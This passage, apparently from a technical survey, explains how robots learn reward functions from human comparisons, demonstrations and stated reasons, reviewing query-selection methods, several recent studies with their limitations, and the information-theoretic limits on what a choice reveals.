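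The slides from Stanford give a rough idea of how many queries it takes to learn a usable driving reward. In the simulation they describe, the car drove erratically before any queries, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

Sadigh also tested the system with people, who each answered only ten queries. Their answers adjusted a starting belief that already favoured sensible driving. People tended to prefer drives produced by their learned weights to drives produced by altered weights, but most people ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh attributes this similarity to the small set of features and the simulator. The study shows that people can answer machine-built queries, but not whether ten answers are enough to learn one driver's preferences.

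The program plans only one question ahead, because the best sequence of questions is too hard to compute in general. Sadigh proves that, with about three times as many questions, this program removes at least 95 per cent of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove. The proof ignores errors from sampling and from an imperfect search. It also covers only volume, so the earlier caution about spaces with many weights applies.

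### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal can choose questions that people can't answer reliably, a flaw that doesn't appear in the cup example because the answers there are error-free. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast it should reach for a plate, and its belief is uniform between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question that splits this range in half might compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, and nobody could see the difference.

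Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, because the person is equally likely to pick either, even though the answer carries no information. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stops at a local optimum before it finds such a pair.

They proposed choosing the query with the largest *information gain*, which is the amount by which the program expects the answer to reduce the uncertainty in its belief:

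$$I(w; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the answer and $H$ is entropy. The first term measures how unsure the program is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights that the person might have. A query scores well when the program can't predict the answer but the person would give it without hesitation. For identical trajectories both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible score. The formula favors easy questions without a separate term for ease, because an answer the person is unsure of provides little information about the weights.

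Comparing C and D with a second pair shows the size of the effect when the person can make mistakes. The reliable judge in the earlier example had a rationality coefficient β of 5 with weights of 1 and 2, which is the same as β = 15 when the weights sum to 1. We assume that the program's belief is uniform between 0.44 and 1. The second pair's differences are a tenth as large, with speeds of 0.6 and 0.535 and clearances of 0.4 and 0.425, but its break-even weight is also 0.72.

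| Pair | Volume removal score | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| The close pair | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.008 bits |

Volume removal rates the two questions as equally good, although the first is worth about fifty times as much as the second.

Bıyık and colleagues ran both methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly chosen reward functions for each. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four. The next table lists the average number of wrong answers the simulated people gave per run. The last two columns come from runs in which they could also answer "about equal".

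| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, "about equal" allowed | Information gain, "about equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing objects into baskets | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Random questions led to only slightly more mistakes than questions chosen by information gain, so the questions chosen by volume removal were unusually hard. The advantage of information gain was largest in the early queries, when a wrong answer can distort the choice of every later question.

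Bıyık and colleagues tested the methods with people, fifteen in the driving and tossing simulations and twelve with a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three settings, and in both simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from them. However, they had first ranked a list of features described in plain language, a step meant to make their answers more consistent. The program never received the ranking, but participants had already thought about their reasons before choosing.

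Information gain also determines when the program stops. Each question gets a threshold in bits, based on factors such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops once no available question would bring more information than its threshold. If the belief about the cup had narrowed to the range from 0.44 to 0.72, a pair with differences as large as those between C and D would bring only 0.17 bits. With a threshold of 0.2 bits per question, the program would stop unless it could find a pair with larger differences.

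### What limits the gain

Choosing a question and finding the trajectories to show both take computing time. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and chose among those. They left the Fetch robot out of the final comparison of learned behaviour because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. A program can save time by choosing a batch of questions at once, but then the answers to the early questions can't influence the later ones in that batch.

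As Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, the score also depends on a model of the person. A program that overestimates how reliable people are will choose pairs that are too close, and the answers will be less useful than predicted. The program can learn part of this model along the way, as they show for the smallest difference that a person notices. When the program had to estimate that threshold, it still learned faster with the "about equal" option than without it, though more slowly than when the threshold was given. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024), this way of choosing questions extends to feedback other than comparisons, as long as someone can model how people give it.

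Better questions cannot fix a list of features that leaves out something the person cares about. If the person chose B because a slow arm spills less coffee, asking about average speed and clearance will not bring spilling into the reward function. The program will find the weights on the listed features that best approximate a preference for not spilling, and it may end up with very little uncertainty about them. Some researchers therefore let the program ask about features as well, which requires more than a one-word answer from the person.

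Finally, there have to be good questions to choose from. Three recorded trajectories make only three pairs. If none of the remaining pairs in the cup example has a break-even weight between 0.44 and 1, no selection rule can find a useful question. The Stanford slides make the same point about language models, where a larger pool of candidate pairs gives the selection rule more to choose from. The size of the pool matters most in offline learning, where the robot cannot produce new behaviour to create more pairs.

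All of these results come from reward functions with a handful of weights. Neural networks have thousands or more, and a program cannot maintain an accurate probability distribution over all of them. It can use a rough substitute, such as the disagreement within an ensemble, but when Christiano and colleagues chose questions this way, the results were sometimes worse than choosing at random. For large reward models, most of the reduction in the number of questions has come from prior knowledge.

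### Starting from demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that comparisons are inefficient because the program tries to learn a continuous, high-dimensional function from yes-or-no answers. Demonstrations carry much more information, so their method, DemPref, uses both. Bıyık (2022) describes the process in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. The person first gives a few demonstrations, which set the program's initial belief, and the program then refines that belief with questions. The demonstrations don't have to be excellent, since they only need to narrow the search roughly.

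The number of comparisons a demonstration saves depends on the number of weights. In the cup example, a demonstration that narrows the weight on clearance to a range 0.3 wide replaces fewer than two perfect questions. A demonstration that narrowed ten independent weights by the same proportion would provide about 17 bits. Since each answer provides at most one bit, this would save the person at least 17 comparisons.

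### Reusing the robot's own experience

PEBBLE (2021) gets more out of each answer by rescoring its stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so one answer about clearance can correct the scores of thousands of earlier movements. The robot also explores without any reward before the first query, so that the early queries can show varied behaviour.

PEBBLE still needs many answers. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used its standard schedule for simulated robot-arm tasks of 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, which adds up to 5,000 comparisons after 500,000 steps. At the speed of the raters in the 2017 experiments, that would take about five hours per task. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent when Cao and colleagues cut each batch from 50 comparisons to 5, for a total of 500, and also when they kept full batches but collected them a quarter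 as often, for a total of 1,250.

### Correcting a rough reward

Engineers can often write down part of what they want. For the cup, they might reward progress towards the far side of the desk and forget about the laptop. Cao and colleagues keep such a rough reward and use comparisons only to learn a correction:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0)$$

Here $r_0$ is the rough reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r'$ is a correction from a neural network, which is trained by applying the usual Bradley–Terry loss to the sum $r_0 + r'$. The network's output lies between −1 and 1, and the program rescales the rough reward to a similar size, so the correction can outweigh the rough reward where the two conflict. The rough reward can come from an engineer, a language model that writes code, or inverse reinforcement learning.

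The rough reward guides the robot towards the task from the start, so the person soon sees attempts worth comparing. Training on rough rewards alone never got above 60 per cent success on two simulated tasks, but adding the learned correction raised success to 100 per cent. With the reduced batches and schedules that hurt PEBBLE, versions built on an engineer's or a language model's reward still succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Even a rough reward with its sign reversed did no lasting harm. The correction network takes the rough reward $r_0$ as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour.

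A simulated judge gave the answers in all these tests. For one task, opening a window, five volunteers answered 400 queries in total, and the corrected reward led to faster learning and more successes than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each segment's cumulative reward above the animation as a "soft reference". The volunteers could ignore this number, but their answers are weaker evidence about unaided judgement than answers based on the animations alone.

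Cao and colleagues also moved policies trained in simulation to a real Franka arm. In the hardest task, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, policies trained with the corrected reward succeeded 85 per cent of the time after 600,000 training steps, while those trained with PEBBLE never succeeded. By then the simulated judge had answered 6,000 queries for each method. On two easier tasks PEBBLE nearly caught up. It reached 95 and 90 per cent by the end of the test, and the corrected reward reached 100 and 95.

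Accurate answers were still necessary even with prior knowledge. On a button-pressing task, the version built on an engineer's reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time when the simulated judge gave 10 per cent wrong answers, but only 46 per cent of the time when it gave 15 per cent. At that higher error rate, the method it extends succeeded only 2 per cent of the time.

### Borrowing answers from other tasks

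People's preferences about different tasks overlap. Someone who dislikes jerky movement in a robot that opens doors will probably dislike it in one that closes drawers. Hejna and Sadigh used this overlap in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022). Their program trains a reward model on many earlier tasks to find a starting point from which a few training steps on answers about a new task will produce a good reward model for it.

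However, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, say this pretraining needs roughly ten thousand or more answers across about ten earlier tasks, followed by hundreds to thousands on the new one. When they gave the method only 100 answers on each of three earlier simulated robot-arm tasks and another 100 on the new task, it performed poorly throughout. Pretraining of this kind is worthwhile only if the robot will later learn many related tasks.

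PrefO2O needs no human answers on the new task. Graduate students and staff who had seen robot arms at work made 100 comparisons for each earlier task, so a new task usually drew on 200 or 300 answers. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and the difference between two lists represents a comparison. When the robot practises a new task, the program pairs up its attempts and finds earlier comparisons whose trajectories differ in a similar way. It then takes a vote among the earlier answers to predict which new attempt is better. The result counts for less when those answers conflict or when the new pair resembles nothing in the earlier data. PEBBLE uses the resulting labels to train the policy, starting from the reward model learned on the earlier tasks.

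In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that PrefO2O matched or beat training from scratch on comparisons made for the new task. They describe these comparisons as real human feedback in their summary, but a program computed them from the task's true reward. PrefO2O's success rate fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when it moved between different robot arms. On a physical Kinova arm, it stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10, while an earlier transfer method succeeded in 2 and 1 of 10, respectively.

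Wang and colleagues then found that the trajectories that the network rated higher made more progress towards the object and, less consistently, were more direct and smoother. Almost everyone wants these qualities from a robot arm. But the borrowed answers contain no information about a person's worry about a particular laptop if nothing in the earlier tasks needed protecting. Wang and colleagues list preferences that depend on something absent from every earlier task as an open problem.

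## The case for asking people to say why

Answers reused from earlier tasks contain nothing about a particular laptop, but the person watching the robot could mention it. A program that records only the choice discards what people know about their own reasons, and they then have to answer more questions to supply that information.

The main argument for asking people to say why is that it takes them little extra effort. Much of the work in a comparison goes into understanding the clips, as Christiano and colleagues found when very short ones saved almost no time. After that, giving a reason takes only a few more words, and the program can learn more from those words than from the choice. If the program measures seven features, naming one of them provides up to 2.8 bits of information, while the choice provides at most one. A person explaining a choice in free language can also mention something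 that the program doesn't measure at all. People who hold this view can accept everything that comparisons have achieved and still claim that the same person, watching the same clips, could have taught the robot more.

### One more question about the same pair

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tried the simplest version of this idea on simulated driving. After each comparison, they also asked people which feature was most responsible for their preference. People picked from the list of features in the reward function, so their program did not have to interpret language.

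To learn from the answer, the program needs a probability for each possible reason. Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in return. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two trajectories on that feature:

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta^f w_f\,|\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta^f w_i\,|\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|}}$$

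Here $\Phi_f(A)$ is the total of feature $f$ along trajectory A, $w_f$ is the feature's weight, and the sum runs over all features. The coefficient $\beta^f$ is the counterpart of β for naming features. The formula suits features that the person wants more of, because a negative weight would make the person less likely to name a feature, however much they disliked it. Basu and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of the whole product when they estimate $\beta^f$ from people's answers.

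The cup example shows what asking people why can add. Suppose the program also measures steadiness, meaning how level the cup stays, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trajectory A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.8, with their speeds and clearances unchanged. One person worries mostly about the laptop and another mostly about spilling.

| | Worried about the laptop | Worried about spilling |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on speed, clearance and steadiness | 1, 2, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 2 |
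| Return of A | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Return of B | 2.20 | 2.35 |
| Probability of choosing B (β = 5) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of naming clearance ($\beta^f$ = 2.5) | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Probability of naming steadiness ($\beta^f$ = 2.5) | 0.11 | 0.73 |

B beats A by 0.85 for both people, so a choice of B doesn't help distinguish them. If the person then gives clearance as the reason, the odds that the laptop is the main worry rise from even to about 6.5 to 1.

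Asking why helps most when several features favour the same trajectory. If the program measured only speed and clearance, a person who never made mistakes would choose B exactly when clearance contributed more than speed, so the choice alone would reveal the reason.

Basu and colleagues multiply the probability of the choice by the probability of the reason, treating the two answers as independent once the weights are fixed. Someone who picks the wrong trajectory by mistake can therefore still show what matters to them through the reason they give. The program uses both answers to update its estimate of the weights, then chooses the next pair by volume removal, taking into account every possible combination of choice and reason.

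The seven features were closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and not reversing. The program chose from 7,000 questions that the researchers had built in advance from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions. Each drive shown was the best under some reward function, so people were in effect choosing between reward functions.

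Basu and colleagues began with simulated judges, using 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions for each. Adding the feature question brought the program's estimate closer to the true weights, and a car that followed the learned weights lost less of the true return. As the simulated judges became worse at naming features, the results fell towards those of comparisons alone, so poor answers to the feature question did little harm.

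The program learned more from judges who could skip the feature question when several features contributed about equally than from judges who always had to answer. In a test with one set of true weights, the program placed 80 per cent of its probability close to those weights when judges could skip, and 60 per cent when they couldn't. But when the researchers had the program account for possible skips while choosing its questions, the figure dropped to 23 per cent. They had expected a better model of the person to help, and suspect that the change interacts badly with volume removal.

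### Did the reasons help, or the easier questions?

In a pilot with a few real users, Basu and colleagues estimated β, the reliability of the choices themselves, at 1.6 when people only compared drives and at a surprisingly higher 5.65 when they also named a feature. If two trajectories' returns differ by 0.6, as in the original cup example, people would pick the better one 72 per cent of the time at the lower β and 97 per cent at the higher.

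The pilot can't show whether thinking about reasons made people better judges or whether they were given easier comparisons. Users gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that the feature question had improved their comparisons. But Basu and colleagues point out that the two programs asked about different pairs. The program that asked for reasons favored pairs of drives that differed on only a few features, which made the reasons more informative and may also have made the choices easier. Bıyık and colleagues later found that volume removal picks unusually hard comparisons, which makes easier questions a serious possibility.

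In the main study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 questions of each type. The program learned two reward functions for each person, one from comparisons alone and one from comparisons with reasons. Each person then saw the best drive under each reward function in ten new traffic situations and chose between them. They picked the drive from the reward function learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time. They also rated it higher on whether it matched what they wanted, whether they would like to ride in the car, and whether it balanced safety and efficiency.

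That is a large difference, but the hundred choices came from only ten people. The study also gave both methods the same number of questions rather than the same amount of the person's time, and 20 questions with reasons required 40 answers. Some of that time could have gone into more comparisons. However, the comparison method did choose its questions actively, so the study tested asking for reasons against the second view's approach and not just against random pairs, although researchers improved on the selection rule a year later.

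People can only name features that they understand. A driver understands "distance from other cars" but not the numbers inside a neural network. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limit of their method, and it matters more now that most reward models are neural networks. Even so, the idea has lasted. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on robot arms, cites the 2018 study. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on choices between trajectories and on labels that give the reason, such as safety, smoothness or predictability.

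### Learning from what people leave out

A reason also contains information about the features it doesn't mention. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to describe which features mattered to a choice, and treat every other feature as irrelevant. They then make new training examples by swapping the irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the person's answer the same.

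Suppose someone prefers B to A and mentions only clearance. The program swaps the speeds, so that A becomes slow and B becomes fast, and records that the person would still choose B. The number of new examples grows quickly with more features. If a person mentions two features out of ten, the other eight can be swapped in 255 combinations, so one answer produces 255 additional comparisons without asking the person anything more.

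These comparisons assume that people don't care about the features they leave unmentioned. Suppose a person has weights of 1 for speed, 2 for clearance and 1.5 for steadiness. They choose B and mention only clearance, which contributed the most, though they also care a good deal about steadiness. If the program swaps the steadiness values and leaves the rest alone, A's return becomes 2.4 and B's becomes 2.25. The person would now choose A, but the program has recorded B. People often give only their main reason, so a program that makes this assumption will sometimes learn from preferences they don't hold.

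Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, where each option is a short list of features and the program does not have to plan any movement. The method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than one that used choices alone, and in a user study the extra questions did not significantly increase people's effort.

In robotics studies, people are more likely to explain their choices in their own words. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) put an optional text box after each comparison. The language model GPT-4 identified which features each comment mentioned, whether the comment was positive, and whether the feature's value was high or low. The program then searched the preferred clip for the stretch that fitted the description, such as the moments when the robot was farthest from people. It trained the reward model to score that stretch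 higher, or lower if the comment was a complaint. These reasons also help the program identify which moments in a clip led to the choice.

In simulation, the method learned faster from 200 queries than ordinary preference learning did from 400. But the simulated judge gave its reasons directly as features, so this test excluded any errors GPT-4 might make in interpreting people's reasons. Holk and colleagues then recruited 40 online participants, half of whom could add reasons, to judge a simulated robot moving among three people. Each group made 400 choices about the same pairs. The policy trained with reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, and the one trained without them reached about 0.6.

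Participants who could give reasons did so for 61 per cent of the choices where they had a preference. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on which features the reasons mentioned 86 per cent of the time, but about 12 per cent of the features it reported were not in the person's reason. It had most trouble with speed, which can be good for reaching the goal and bad for the comfort of people nearby. An invented reason is worse than a missing one, because the program can use the choice alone when there is no reason. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also attaches free-form reasons to comparisons and aims to keep the reward model from relying on the wrong feature.

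### Saying what should change

If most of the information is in the words, the person may not need to see a second trajectory. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show people one trajectory at a time and ask how it should change. An answer might be "move farther from the stove". The study extends *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) with a method for choosing which trajectory to show.

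The robot first has to learn how sentences relate to movements. It trains on pairs of trajectories, each pair labeled with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. These sentences don't express a preference. "Move faster" is the right label whenever the second trajectory is faster, even for someone who wants the robot to slow down.

One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of the same length. Training places both in a shared space, in which a sentence should point in the direction of the change it describes:

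$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

Here $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the embeddings of the two trajectories and $\psi$ is the embedding of the sentence. The dot product $\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)$ is large when $\psi$ points the same way as the change from $\phi_A$ to $\phi_B$. An additional term keeps the embeddings from growing too long, since the program could otherwise lower the loss just by lengthening them. In tests on new trajectories and sentences, the sentence's embedding pointed the right way 85 per cent of the time in one simulator and 83 per cent in the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

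The program can now treat a sentence as a comparison. If someone watches a trajectory with embedding $\phi$ and says a sentence with embedding $\psi$, the program assumes that they would prefer an imaginary trajectory at $\phi + \psi$ to the one they saw. It also assumes that they mentioned the change they wanted most, and so would prefer $\phi + \psi$ to $\phi + \psi'$, where $\psi'$ stands for any other sentence they could have said. The loss has a part for each assumption:

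$$L = -\log P(\phi + \psi \succ \phi) \;-\; \delta \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(\phi + \psi \succ \phi + \psi'_j)$$

The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model, $k$ is the number of alternative sentences the program samples, and δ sets how much the second part counts.

Suppose the shared space had two dimensions, speed and clearance. "Move farther from the laptop" would be (0, 1) and "move faster" would be (1, 0). With weights of 1 for speed and 2 for clearance, moving farther away adds 2 to the return, so the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to the person preferring the improved trajectory. Moving faster would add only 1, so the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the person preferring clearance over speed. During training, the first part of the loss pushes the weight on clearance above zero, and the second pushes it above the weight on speed. In both of Hirota and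 colleagues' simulators, the two parts together worked better than either alone.

The second assumption can mislead the program. When an arm almost touches the laptop, people will mention the laptop even if they usually care more about speed, because extra clearance would be the biggest improvement. If the reward were a weighted sum, the starting trajectory would cancel out of the calculation, and the program would treat the remark as evidence of a large weight on clearance. Hirota and colleagues instead use a neural network for the reward, which can learn, given enough feedback, that extra clearance is worth more when there is little of it.

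### Ten people and a spoon

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without hitting a pan on the stove below. Each person gave feedback on 20 queries with each method, typing sentences in one and choosing from pairs of trajectories in the other. Half started with each method. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory that scored highest under the reward learned so far.

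Survey scores were 23.9 per cent higher on average for the language method than for comparisons, and ratings of the trajectories were also higher over the session. Each language query took 11.3 per cent less time, including typing, because people watched one trajectory instead of two and didn't have to choose between two that were nearly equal. Nine of the ten people were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, and only one with that of comparisons. But eight called comparisons convenient, while six said the same of language.

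On average, the participants were 24 years old and rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5. All of them had just taken part in a study in which they corrected the same robot with sentences, so they had practised one of the two methods. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias.

A bigger problem for the wider debate is that the program picked the pairs for the comparison method at random. The result therefore favours language over random comparisons, but doesn't show whether language beats well-chosen ones. The simulations don't show this either, because they include several ways of choosing which trajectory to show before asking for a sentence, but always use random comparisons.

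Another study with ten people tested active selection for language, and survey scores rose by 8.3 per cent. The improvement in the trajectories was not statistically significant. The study had only 32 trajectories and 20 queries, so random and active selection overlapped heavily and there was little chance of finding a difference.

The language method also required preparation that its time per query doesn't include. Before anyone could teach the arm, the researchers collected 321 trajectories and paired them with sentences about three hand-made features: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success at picking up the spoon. They used a language model to rephrase the sentences, which brought the total to 496. The robot could therefore understand many ways of asking it to avoid the pan, but not a remark about an object missing from the training data. This weakens one of the best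 arguments for language, that a person can mention something the engineers forgot. Hirota and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained models could supply descriptions of more objects. They also note that people often say things like "Be careful around that stove", which doesn't specify any single change.

### What it costs to explain

The extra effort matters most to people who tire easily. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to learn how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how much distance it should keep. Each person gave their preferences by filling in a questionnaire, comparing pairs of settings, and commenting freely in speech or text.

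The comments took a little over six minutes on average and ranged from 4 to 226 words. The comparison method required 153 answers. The researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent exhaustion, and by then they had given only about 41. At that pace, a full set would have taken nearly two hours. People also rated comparisons as more demanding on every measure of workload.

This is strong evidence against asking people to compare everything, but few supporters of comparisons would do that. A program that chose its questions by information gain would have needed fewer of them, although Shankar and colleagues argue that even active methods are too demanding for these users. The study also doesn't show that comments lead to better behaviour. Because the comparisons were unfinished, there was nothing to test the resulting rules against, so the evidence for the rules is that participants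 and occupational therapists judged them suitable. The questionnaire was the quickest method, at just over four minutes. When engineers already know which settings matter, asking about them directly may be simplest.

Words can also supplement feedback other than comparisons. In *QuickLAP* (2025), people physically corrected a simulated vehicle while explaining what they wanted. The learned behaviour was closer to the target than with words or physical corrections alone, but people did not find it clearly easier to give both at once. Across these studies, giving reasons seems to take little time, but the evidence that it takes little effort is weaker. If a robot asks for a reason after every choice, people may leave more of the boxes blank as the session goes on.

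### Words for features, demonstrations for weights

People are better at saying what matters than how much it matters. A program can learn from "Stay away from my laptop" which distance to measure, but not whether 20 centimetres is enough or how long a detour is worth taking. Behaviour can show both, so two recent systems use words to pick the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the objects, describe each state. A demonstration in which the arm curves around the laptop might also bring it closer to the person, and a reward model trained on a few such demonstrations could mistakenly learn to reward being near the person.

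Each demonstration comes with an instruction. A language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant, producing a *mask*. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop. The program then discourages the reward from depending on anything else:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\bigr|$$

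Here $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to number $j$. If noise in the person's position changes the reward from 0.6 to 0.9, that change adds 0.3 to the loss. Training adds this penalty to the usual loss of inverse reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations still determine how the relevant numbers affect the reward.

Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but the program could then never recover from a mistake in the mask. Hwang and colleagues found that deletion worked well with perfect masks and badly with masks from a language model, while the penalty worked despite the errors. Their method did up to 15 per cent better than an earlier one that gave the reward model the instruction without a mask, and the earlier method needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

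Demonstrations can also clarify a vague instruction. If someone only says "Stay away", the program gives a language model both the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the table suggests that the person meant the table. The language model recovered the intended instruction 76 per cent of the time. When it wrote masks directly from the vague instructions, only 53 per cent of the numbers it marked as relevant were relevant. This rose to 71 per cent after clarification, compared with 79 per cent for instructions that were clear to begin with.

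On a real Franka arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, trajectories selected by the learned reward lost 45 per cent less of the true return than those selected without a mask. Hwang and colleagues used demonstrations throughout, but the penalty doesn't depend on them. A program could add it to the Bradley–Terry loss and fit the weights to comparisons.

A mask can only remove things from a fixed list. ALGAE, from Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, works out which features are relevant before learning how they affect the reward, and it can add missing ones. FLEX, from Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can add, remove and broaden features as a person corrects the robot. If someone says "Don't go near the laptop", a language model writes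 code that measures the distance to the laptop. If a phone then appears on the desk and the person objects to the robot going near that too, FLEX can broaden the feature to cover electronic devices. If an earlier remark led the robot to pay attention to a wooden bowl that turns out not to matter, FLEX can remove that feature. Demonstrations then set the weights on the remaining features.

FLEX scored at least 0.91 out of 1 in seven simulated navigation problems that required different combinations of these edits. ALGAE scored 1.00 when the program only had to add a feature, but 0.59 when it had to broaden one. In separate tests, FLEX's language model made the wrong edit in 4 to 9 per cent of attempts, depending on the type of edit.

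Twelve people then corrected simulated arms carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball, and rated FLEX above ALGAE on task performance and on understanding what they meant. The researchers showed them a target trajectory and asked them to correct the robot until its path matched, so they were not expressing their own preferences. This makes the methods easy to compare, but it favours preferences that a language model can guess, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Lee and colleagues say that FLEX fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive.

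The strict division between words and demonstrations also discards some of what people say. When someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop," the robot already measures the distance to the laptop, and the person wants that distance to have more weight. FLEX does not use this information and learns the weight only from demonstrations.

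## What a choice leaves undetermined

The three views disagree first about how much a program loses when it records a choice without a reason. Part of the loss follows from counting. There are $2^n$ possible records of answers to $n$ two-way questions, so the program can tell apart at most $2^n$ reward functions. One bit is the information needed to separate two equally likely possibilities, so each answer carries at most one bit. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that, for this reason, programs that learn from choices often have to select their questions. Selection can bring each answer closer to one bit, but not above it. To find ten independent weights, each with 100 possible values, a program has to separate $10^{20}$ combinations, which takes at least 67 two-way answers.

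The answer to a question with $k$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. A choice between two options therefore carries at most 1 bit, and naming one of seven features as the reason adds at most $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits. Together they can carry almost four times as much information as the choice alone. A person reaches this limit only if every answer is equally likely beforehand and they never make a mistake. Someone who names the same feature nearly every time soon provides much less information.

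### When a reason adds information

In the cup example, trajectory A is faster and trajectory B stays farther from the laptop. If these are the only two features, an error-free choice implies the reason, because the person picks B exactly when its extra clearance outweighs A's extra speed. This happens when $w$, the weight on clearance, is above 0.44, where the two weights sum to 1.

Exchanging the two clearances gives C a speed of 0.8 and a clearance of 0.7, and D a speed of 0.4 and a clearance of 0.2 (these replace the earlier trajectories with the same letters). Anyone who values both features picks C, so the program learns about $w$ only from the reason for the choice, not from the choice itself. The differences in speed and clearance are as large as before, so clearance mattered more only if $w$ is above 0.44. Under a uniform prior on $w$, the probability of the answer "clearance mattered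 more" is 0.56, and learning which feature mattered more provides 0.99 bits of information on average.

Supporters of well-chosen questions can reply that the program should have asked about A and B, where the choice alone gives the same 0.99 bits. With two features and no mistakes, a reason helps only by making up for a badly chosen pair.

This illustration changes with a third feature. Suppose steadiness also counts, A scores 0.3 on it and B scores 0.8, and the program assigns equal probability to every division of the weight among the three features. The choice between A and B then provides 0.72 bits of information. A person who picks B may have done so mainly for clearance or steadiness, and naming the main feature adds 0.80 bits on average. If all three features favoured the same trajectory by equal amounts, the choice would provide no information and the reason would provide 1.58 bits.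 With more than two features, a reason can add information whether the features conflict or agree.

### When more answers do not help

The one-bit limit makes learning slow, and more answers can make up for that, but no number of answers can distinguish two reward functions that predict the same answer to every possible query. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data could single out the true reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited feedback of various kinds. They also ask whether the remaining uncertainty matters. If every remaining reward function leads to the same best policy, the robot can use any of them.

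Several changes to a reward function leave the best policy as it was. One can multiply all rewards by the same positive number, or change the rewards for steps that can never happen. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

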